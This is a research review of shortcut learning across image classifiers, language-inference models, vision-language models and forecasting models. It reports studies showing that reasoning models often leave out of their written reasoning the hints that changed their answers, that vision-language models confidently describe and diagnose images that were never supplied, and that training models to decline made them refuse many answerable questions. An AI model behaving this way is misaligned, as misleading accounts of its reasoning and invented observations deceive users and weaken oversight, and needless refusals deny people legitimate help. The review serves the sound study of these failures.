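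Signs of one disease can also affect predictions of another. *RoentMod* describes a generator that adds a chosen disease to a normal chest X-ray. Adding one disease raised the probability that existing models gave to other diseases. This intervention is less controlled than swapping a marker, because the generator may also add signs of diseases that often accompany the chosen one.

Networks can use medical images to predict things that have no plausible connection with them. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, Hill and colleagues trained a convolutional network that predicted from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans. Eating beans presumably doesn't change how a knee looks, but the X-rays may carry information about a patient's sex, weight or clinic, which could be correlated with diet. The prediction alone doesn't show which pattern the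 network used, and the network's heatmaps were spurious.

### Texture and shape

Some of the signals networks rely on belong to the object itself but differ from the ones people use. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by their shape or by their texture, the fine, repeating pattern of a surface such as fur. The researchers used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks sorted these into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. For three other networks, the figure was between 17% and 43%.

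The team then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so the training images must have caused much of the preference for texture. Ordinary photographs make that preference easy to learn. A network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs. When it was trained on the repainted photographs instead, it did so for only 10% of them.

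The cue-conflict test became a standard, but later researchers found faults in it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture fills the background as well as the object, and that it includes colours and bits of outline. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary models' shape scores as much as training on repainted images did.

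Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the score itself, because a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Recognition is poor in practice. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet category, they named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average.

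Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them, reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with their captions.

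| | 3 × 3 squares shuffled | 6 × 6 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and have no built-in preference for texture. But their interventions differed in strength. By their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape, so it's safer to compare models within a column than to compare columns. Within columns, better training made the same architecture less fragile, and CLIP came close to people in every column. What networks rely on also depends on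 the task. Smoothing harmed networks trained on satellite images much more, and removing colour harmed those trained on medical images more.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from ten categories with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture, and showed each cue alone. ResNet-50's texture preference was almost even at 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models trained on very large image collections, preferred shape. Because these images contain no conflict, the test measures how well a model can use each cue, not which cue it relies on when both are present.

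Some models still favour texture in conflict tests. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the images themselves as well as their labels, also favour shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues gave the original images to models that answer questions about pictures, and the models' answers matched the shape between 53% and 74% of the time. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one from 2018. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels depend heavily on small local patterns, and training with language usually reduces this.

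Current models differ from people, and from one another, in other biases. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) combined the coarse, blurred part of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the blurred object 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. When two pictures stood side by side, Gemma-4-12B named the left one 72.2% of the time, compared with 51.2% for people. Every category appeared equally often on each side, so the model's bias must come from position.

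### Patterns people can't see

A person can look for a tag or a texture in an image, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks can also learn from patterns too faint for anyone to notice. The study used adversarial changes, which are tiny adjustments to the pixels, calculated to make a trained network give a chosen wrong answer.

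The team started with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they picked a new category at random, altered the pixels slightly until a trained network assigned the photograph to that category, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". Nearly all the labels in the resulting dataset looked wrong to a person.

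A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for a network trained normally. It could hardly have learned this from visible features, because the new labels had been chosen without regard to them. The imperceptible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and help to identify them.

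One objection is that the altered pictures might contain faint visible traces of the new category. In a second version, the team always changed each category to the next one, so every dog became a "frog". A network that relied on visible features would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero, but the new network still got 43.7% right. The evidence is strong because the researchers controlled which patterns matched the labels, but it doesn't show how much an ordinarily trained network depends on such patterns.

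Fine detail can also matter in practice. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied systems that learn what good products look like and flag anything unusual. One, D2Neighbors, compares pixels, while another, PatchCore, uses features from a deep network. When the team switched from a crude method of shrinking the photographs, which leaves fine noise, to a better one that smooths it away, the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 for D2Neighbors and to 0.85 for PatchCore. The share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input removed almost all of the drop in both systems, which confirms that fine noise was the cause.

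### Do foundation models escape?

A foundation model is trained once on broad data, often without task labels, and developers then add small classifiers for the tasks they need. Kauffmann and colleagues found that these models still learn shortcuts, although broad data might be expected to reduce the influence of quirks in any one collection. They also found that classifiers for several tasks can inherit shortcuts from the same model.

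They built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, using NIH X-rays and the same online collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. On X-rays from the online collection alone, it was 75.2%, and the detector wrongly classified ten of the 25 COVID-negative X-rays as positive. That is a rate of 40%, though the exact rate is uncertain with so few images. A heatmap method for pairs of images indicated that PubMedCLIP treated COVID-19 X-rays as similar partly because they had writing on them.

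The evidence about ordinary CLIP is stronger because it includes an intervention. Heatmaps suggested that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When researchers put the logo on every test picture, accuracy at telling eight kinds of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they also removed the internal features that responded most to text, accuracy returned to 85.0%. The logo hardly affected SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models trained to recognise different crops of the same picture.

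Those two models had trouble with photographs of fish that also contained people. On a balanced set of such photographs, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. This is weaker evidence, because photographs with people may be harder in other ways. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data, because captions often repeat the writing in a picture and a person in the centre makes two crops easier to match. The explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

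Pathology is a harder test because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) ran 2,000 small tissue images from five medical centres, covering five types of cancer, through ten foundation models that turn each image into a vector. A simple classifier given the vectors from one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

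For each image, the team also took the 50 most similar vectors and divided the number that shared the image's cancer type by the number that shared its centre. Only one model, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. A larger comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, cited in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), also found that none was fully robust to the medical centre, though models trained on more data tended to do better. Researchers were still trying to fix the problem in July 2026, when *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tested further training on ten models, including Virchow2.

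These results show that the vectors contain information about the hospital. To test whether this information affects diagnoses, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. They examined its mistakes on two cancers for which all five centres had supplied images. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, the figure was over 95% among the closest neighbours.

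The hospital therefore contributed to this classifier's errors. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the whole vector, but a trained classifier can give little weight to the parts that encode the hospital. Whether it does depends on its training data. If one hospital supplies most of the cases of a disease, the classifier can learn to rely on the hospital signal, as the pneumonia networks did.

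## Do language and vision-language models use the text and images they are given?

Researchers can look for shortcuts in text by deleting, reordering or counting words. They can also withhold part of the input that a task supposedly requires and see how accurate the model still is. In 2018, two teams did this for natural language inference. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

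### Judging an inference from one sentence

Crowd workers wrote most of the training data. For SNLI, a large dataset, each worker received a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. The label depends on how the two sentences are related, so a classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis, and it got 67.0% right. On MNLI, a more varied dataset with premises from fiction, letters and telephone calls, it got 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

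The clues came from the workers' habits. An easy way to write a true hypothesis is to make the premise more general, so words like "outdoors" and "animal" indicate entailment. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors. To write a false hypothesis, workers often added a negation, so "nobody" and "never" indicate contradiction. Neutral hypotheses often added a reason or purpose that the premise didn't mention.

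Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. On one of them, their classifier scored 86.6% without the premise, higher than the 80.6% of the best published model that used it.

These results show that the datasets contain shortcuts, but not how much ordinary models rely on them. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test cases into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that received both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy cases and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap fits the researchers' conclusion that such models rely heavily on the shortcuts, though the easy cases may also be easier in other ways. But a model that relied only on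 the same shortcuts as the classifier would have got almost every hard case wrong, so a score of 72.7% means that the best model also used the premise.

### Word overlap

A model can use both the premise and the hypothesis and still rely on a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models treated a hypothesis as true whenever all its words appeared in the premise. This rule works for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but fails for "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It usually works in MNLI, where 2,158 training pairs fit the rule and 261 contradict it.

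McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate a test set called HANS. The rule gives the right answer for half of its 30,000 sentence pairs. HANS also tests two narrower versions of the rule. Under the first, a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, but "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't mean that the actor danced. Under the second, a premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it, but "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't mean that the artist slept.

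Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, answered "entailment" to almost everything. On pairs where the rules fail, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair whose hypothesis swapped the subject and object. These results are stronger evidence than a hypothesis-only score because the shortcut and the correct answer disagree on these pairs. Other work had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects well enough to match verbs to their subjects, so McCoy and colleagues mostly attribute the failure to training data that did too little to teach BERT to use that information for this task.

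But the training data didn't fully determine the outcome. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), copies of BERT with similar MNLI scores got between 5% and 55% of the contradicting word-overlap cases right. The copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained varied similarly on pixelated photographs. Ordinary training still produces the same weakness in BERT, which averaged 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the contradicting word-overlap cases in *UNMASK* (2026).

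### What current language models do with the same task

Large language models usually answer such questions without special training on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them in November 2026, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by deleting whole classes of words. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

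retention = (accuracy on altered text − chance) / (accuracy on original text − chance)

With all the nouns deleted, the seven models that answer directly kept 36–70% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items from each task. It's unclear whether other reasoning models would also show such a small difference between the two tasks.

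A model might do well on damaged MNLI items because it saw the originals in training. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 under instructions to avoid the known clues. When nouns were removed, all eight models retained more on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed clues such as "not", the models retained less on the MNLI-style pairs (42–59%) than on the others (62–74%). Grok 4.7 was not run on this version. The reversal is good evidence that the models use the clues, although the two sets also differ in other ways, such as sentence length, and only one volunteer checked the label for most pairs.

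With the full text, the same models correctly classified 93–98% of the pairs that lacked the known clues. So they can judge an inference without those clues, but they also benefit from them, and a high MNLI score doesn't show whether they used them. Having language models write the test doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4.

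Models can also answer without part of the input because they learned the answer in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave six models yes-or-no questions about biomedical research without the passages that contained the evidence. The models kept 64–89% of their advantage over guessing, measured by AUC. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were probably using biomedical knowledge from their training.

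### Does a model's written reasoning reveal what it used?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might show which inputs mattered. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the suggested answer with the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

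In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. An input can therefore change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. The researchers could detect this because they had evidence of the hint's effect that didn't come from the model's own account. The percentages may not apply to newer models or to ordinary questions, since both models date from early 2025 and an inserted hint is a special kind of input.

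The opposite can also happen, with the reasoning citing an input that had no effect. The clearest case is an input that didn't exist.

### The Mirage study

A vision-language model takes images as well as text. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford, March 2026) tested what such models do when the image is missing. The researchers wrote 200 questions across 20 categories. Each question referred to an image, such as a request to name the fracture in a chest X-ray. They sent the questions without images and didn't mention that anything was missing. They counted a response as a *mirage* if it described the absent image without expressing any doubt.

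The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding the kind of instructions that benchmark testers commonly use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. The descriptions included details such as licence plates and expiry dates. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, without supplying the images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Some of these diseases, such as heart attack and melanoma, need urgent attention. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

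The team then ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones. For every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. A reader could not tell from the models' written reasoning that the images were missing, because it described visual features and drew conclusions from them just as it did when an image was present.

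Another experiment used ReXVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't process images on the public training questions, about 573,000, with the X-rays removed. On the private test questions, it outperformed all the vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This result shows that a high score on ReXVQA is no evidence that a model can read X-rays. The small model had trained on half a million questions from the same source and could learn which answers tend to be right for which wording, much as Poliak and colleagues' classifier had done. Its score therefore doesn't mean that it is better at radiology. Human scores also depend on how the test is run. In Kang, Wang and colleagues' *HumanVQA* (2026), people's accuracy on a benchmark of image questions changed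 by up to 24 percentage points depending on how long they could look and whether they read the question first.

Asadi and colleagues also compared two prompts that came without an image. The first gave GPT-5.1 only the question, as before, and the second added that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. On the university-level questions of MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five.

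They suggest that when a model answers as if an image were present, it uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess. That is possible, but the added instruction may have changed the answers in other ways, such as by making the model more cautious, and the team did not examine the model's internal values. Some benchmark designers remove questions that models can guess without the image. Whatever the explanation, asking models to guess will miss some questions they can answer without it.

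### What a blind score measures

A model's blind score is its accuracy without images. A model with a high blind score can answer many of the questions without seeing anything, but it may still use an image when it has one. Similarly, a doctor may guess the right diagnosis from a patient's history and still study the X-ray. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that models never use images.

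The figure of 70–80% also includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 70% with images and 45% without them on questions with four options. It seems to retain 45/70 = 64% of its accuracy, but guessing alone would give 25%. The retention formula for altered text corrects for this:

chance-corrected retention = (blind − chance) / (sighted − chance) = (45 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 44%

GPT-5.1's results on MMMU-Pro are close to this example. It answered 47.9% of the questions correctly without images (829 of 1,730) and 76.0% with them, so the simple ratio is 63% and the corrected ratio is 45%. The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions, which make up VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks. A model that scored 80% on VQA-RAD with the images and guessed at random without them would seem to retain 62.5% of its accuracy by the simple ratio, but its corrected ratio would be zero.

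The correction can also change how benchmarks compare. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on two visual benchmarks. The simple ratio was 83% on BLINK and 85% on MathVerse, which makes them seem about equally easy to answer without the images. After correction, the figures were 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse.

Chance-corrected retention still compares only totals, so it can't show whether the image changed any particular answer. In another part of the Mirage study, the researchers came closer to showing this by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. The number removed overstates how many questions can be answered from the text alone, because models also get some right by luck. If three models guessed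 independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³).

Each model got all the remaining questions wrong without the images, so it would score zero on them if it gave the same answers with the images, and about 25% if it guessed again among four options. GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, so it must have used many of the images. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, which are about microscope pictures and have up to five options, it scored 15.4%, less than expected from guessing again. The images rarely helped it correct a wrong answer on that benchmark. GPT-5.1 therefore seems to use images well in one field and poorly in another, which isn't clear from its overall scores of 76.0% on MMMU-Pro and 61.5% on MicroVQA.

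### Questions that need the image

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark of 522 questions that are much harder to answer without seeing the picture or video. They cover things that people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and another model grades them against a checklist written by people.

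GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. The questions list no answer options, so if we take chance as zero, the model retained 12% of its score. Some of that 12% comes from guessing, since some questions have only two plausible answers. When the model tried each question three times without the pictures and videos, it got only four of the 522 right every time. Most of its correct answers on this benchmark therefore depended on the pictures and videos.

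A model that uses an image can still misinterpret it. People scored 93.1% on the same questions. The researchers sorted the mistakes of all 25 models they tested and attributed 53% to visual errors, such as missing a decisive detail or misidentifying a person or object.

The contrast with the Mirage study doesn't show that newer models use images more, because the questions and answer format also differed. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six older and smaller open-weight models on a set of questions from public benchmarks. The models answered 40–69% of the questions correctly with the images and 5–9% without them. Small models may have less knowledge to fall back on, so we can't infer from these results how a large model would do on the same questions.

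A more direct test is to change the image and keep the question the same. Ye and colleagues made pairs of plots in which one labelled point had moved, which changed the correct answer to a question about its position. They gave credit only when a model got both plots right. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both plots, so it scores zero. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 45.5%, so it did use the plots, though not reliably.

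They then trained the model further on geometry problems with diagrams, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. After 400 steps, its accuracy on new geometry problems had risen from 17.5% to about 44%, but its score on the paired plots had dropped to about 41%. Anyone who looked only at the geometry score would have concluded that the model had become better at using images. In shorter training runs, the team replaced every diagram with a plain grey rectangle. When tested with real diagrams, the model trained this way still improved about half as much as one trained with diagrams. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, improved nearly four fifths as much.

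Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs inside the model that it was answering without using an image it had been given. They labelled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image. A simple classifier predicted this label from the internal values of two models with 72% and 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But an answer may stay the same because the image confirmed what the text already suggested, so the label doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. The researchers propose that some mirages come from the text alone and others from a false internal representation of an image, though they didn't test this by altering the internal values.

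### Detecting mirages and training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mirages by the loss function. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it, and prove that their average losses differ by

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

Here *A* is the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question, and *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The difference is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the wording of a yes-or-no question makes one answer 95% likely and the image determines the answer, using the image lowers the loss by only 0.29 bits on average. It would lower the loss by a full bit if the wording gave no clue. When most training answers are easy to guess from the question, a model can get close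 to the lowest possible loss without learning much from the images.

Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the loss does not constrain how a model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues therefore added such cases. Their method first trains the connection between the image encoder and the language model to match questions with the right images. It then trains the language model to answer each question when given the right image, and to decline when given a blank image, a wrong one from the same field or a wrong one from another field.

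Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of unsuitable images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The remaining failures were mostly on wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, the table shows how the results depended on the image:

| Image given with the question | Response counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
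| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method also made models decline some questions that had the right image (last row), and how often this happened varied a lot between runs. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of the questions that had the right image. When the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline unanswerable questions about real images, without any blank or wrong images, the mirage rate rose from 45% to 77%. An automatic judge counted the mirages, and comparison with human labels suggests that it counted too many, both before and after training.

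Another approach checks the image separately, without changing the model. The detector in Miah, Haque and colleagues' *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. At each layer of CLIP, the detector measures how well the question matches the most relevant patches of the image. If the image suits the question, the match usually improves in the later layers.

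The researchers tested the detector with 14 vision-language models on a set in which three quarters of the images were blank or wrong. A system that answered every request would produce mirages on 75% of them, and the models' rates were between 57.3% and 75.0%. Filtering questions with the detector cut the rate to 7.5%, so about one unsuitable image in ten still got through. Adding other checks, including the model's own judgement of whether the image was relevant, brought it down to 5.9–7.2%. The detector can stop a model from answering about an image that was never uploaded, but it doesn't show whether the model uses a suitable image.

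Ye and colleagues tried to train models directly to use images, with the same reward for correct answers as in ordinary training but on problems that can't be solved from the text alone. A typical question asks for the horizontal position of the lowest point in a plot without naming the point, so the model has to find it first. On plots with more points than any in training, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 87.5%, and its score dropped to zero when they replaced the test plots with grey rectangles. Training on the same questions with grey rectangles instead of plots gave almost none of the improvement, even when the model was tested on real plots.

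## Do forecasting models use the series and covariates they are given?

A company that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand usually has data besides past demand, which may include temperature records, a weather forecast and a list of public holidays. A model can accept all these covariates and still produce much the same forecast as it would without them, just as a vision-language model can answer a question without its image.

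### Lag coefficients and attention weights

The classical approach is a regression on past values, or lags. For daily demand in a hot city, it might be

demand(*t*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁·demand(*t* − 1) + *b*₂·demand(*t* − 7) + *b*₃·temperature(*t*)

If *b*₃ is 50 megawatts per degree, each extra degree adds 50 megawatts to the forecast.

A vector autoregression extends this to several series, each of which depends on the past values of all of them. With *p* series and *L* lags, it has *p*²*L* lag coefficients. For 12 monthly lags, that is 108 coefficients with three series and 120,000 with a hundred. With a hundred series, the equation for each one has 1,200 coefficients, but 20 years of monthly data supply only 240 observations to fit them. Statisticians handle this by forcing most coefficients towards zero or by summarising the series in a few common factors.

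Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, compare this model with a single attention layer. Leaving out position codes, the layer's forecast is

forecast = **D** Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(window) **v**(**y**ₜ₋ᵢ)

where **y**ₜ₋ᵢ holds all the series at lag *i*, **v** and **D** are trained functions that are the same for every lag, and the *a*ᵢ are the attention weights. In the autoregression, each lag has its own fixed coefficients. Attention weights change with the window, so one fitted model can emphasise different past months after a spell of high inflation than after a calm one. No single number gives the effect of last month's interest rate, and Chen and Wang warn that attention weights don't test whether one series helps to predict another.

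### Shuffling the input and removing the language model

Researchers reported steady gains on standard datasets with early forecasting transformers, which treated each time step as a token. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues compared several of these transformers with DLinear. DLinear splits a window into a trend and a seasonal part, applies one linear layer to each and adds the results. According to Chen and Wang, it matched or beat the transformers on the datasets tested.

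Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the order of the past readings before giving them to the models. This should make a forecaster that uses order much less accurate, but on some datasets the transformers' accuracy hardly changed. They presumably relied on something that shuffling preserves, such as the average of the readings. The result is limited to the architectures and datasets tested, and doesn't show that attention can't use order.

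Tan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 on forecasters built around a pretrained language model. They removed the language model or replaced it with a basic attention layer, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. The language model, though the largest component of these forecasters, therefore contributed little or nothing to their accuracy.

### Forecasting each series separately

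Later transformers did better by using windows of consecutive readings as tokens. One of them, PatchTST, also processes each series separately with the same weights, so each forecast depends only on that series' own past.

This design cuts connections that might matter, since a demand forecast can no longer use temperature. It can still improve accuracy, because a model that never combines series can't fit the many accidental correlations among a hundred of them. The model also learns one set of weights from all hundred histories. Chen and Wang conclude that neither this design nor the opposite one, which applies attention across the series, is better in every case.

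A model that ignores covariates can score almost as well as one that uses them. On the 42 tasks with covariates in fev-bench, a standard collection of forecasting tasks, TiRex, which uses only the target's own past, had a skill score of 38.7%. This means its error was 38.7% lower than that of a simple forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. A newer model that did use the covariates, t0-alpha, scored 39.7%, and the best model, TimesFM-3.0, scored 48.2%. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), who developed t0-alpha, suggest in *t0* that forecasting the target well from its own past matters most, and that the benchmark doesn't isolate the use of covariates very clearly.

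### Covariates in context

Developers had to fit older forecasters that accepted covariates separately to each dataset. A foundation model such as Chronos-2 or t0 instead receives the past values of the target and its covariates, along with any known future covariate values, and forecasts without changing its weights. It must infer from this one history how the covariates affect the target.

In t0-alpha, each token covers 32 time steps of one series and carries a code marking that series as a target, a past covariate or a known-future covariate. Sixteen of the model's 24 attention layers connect tokens across time within each series. The other eight connect tokens from different series at the same position in time, which lets a covariate such as temperature affect the forecast of a target such as demand. Chronos-2 also alternates between the two kinds of layer.

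In t0, the layers across series let target tokens draw on known-future covariates, but not the reverse, because information about future demand could otherwise leak into training. Suppose each token covered one day and Friday's temperature token could draw on Friday's demand. Temperature is known in advance for the whole period, so its tokens can draw on later days as well as earlier ones. Later layers could then pass Friday's demand to Wednesday's temperature token, and from there to Wednesday's demand token, which training uses to predict Thursday's demand. The model would learn to rely on information it won't have when it makes real forecasts.

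*CITRAS-FM* (Yamaguchi, Suemitsu and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem differently, in a model with only 7 million weights. Information in this model moves only forwards in time, so the known covariates are shifted by one token so that the target's current token can use the covariate values for the next period. Without this shift, skill on the fev-bench tasks with covariates fell from 39.0% to 36.4%.

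Training data with covariates are scarce. Yamaguchi and colleagues create artificial covariates from what is left of each target series after removing its trend and seasonal pattern, for example by marking unusually high values as "events". None of the real series used to train t0-alpha have covariates whose future values are known, so the model learned to use such covariates entirely from artificial series. Some of these artificial series include decoy covariates that have no effect on the target.

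To measure what the covariates add, Meyer and colleagues ran t0-alpha with and without them:

| Covariates supplied | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future values known | 30 | 36.7% | 43.0% | 19 |
| Past values only | 12 | 32.9% | 35.6% | 9 |

The average gains were 6.3 and 2.7 points, but they varied widely between tasks. Grid operators' forecasts of load, wind and solar power halved the error for German electricity prices, and planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the error for a drugstore chain by 43%. On 11 of the 30 tasks where the covariates' future values were known, the covariates made the forecasts worse, by up to 15%.

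A further test on the German prices shows that the model used the timing of the covariates. Shifting them by 16 hours roughly doubled the error. Shuffling them in time also increased the error, though less than removing them did, because their general level still carried some information. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues found that some early transformers made little use of the order of past readings. The test on the German prices doesn't show that the model learned how the covariates affect prices, since it could have matched each hour to past hours with similar load and wind and reused their prices.

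### WhatIf-Bench

The two possibilities lead to different forecasts when a covariate takes a value it has never had before. Ordinary data rarely show what should happen then, so Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *WHATIF-BENCH*, built a test in which the right answer is known. They took 100 series from simulators of a data centre, a power grid, road traffic and a water network. They used the simulators only for each system's normal behaviour and added the effects of covariates by formula, because the simulators often failed or behaved erratically when the researchers changed the settings directly.

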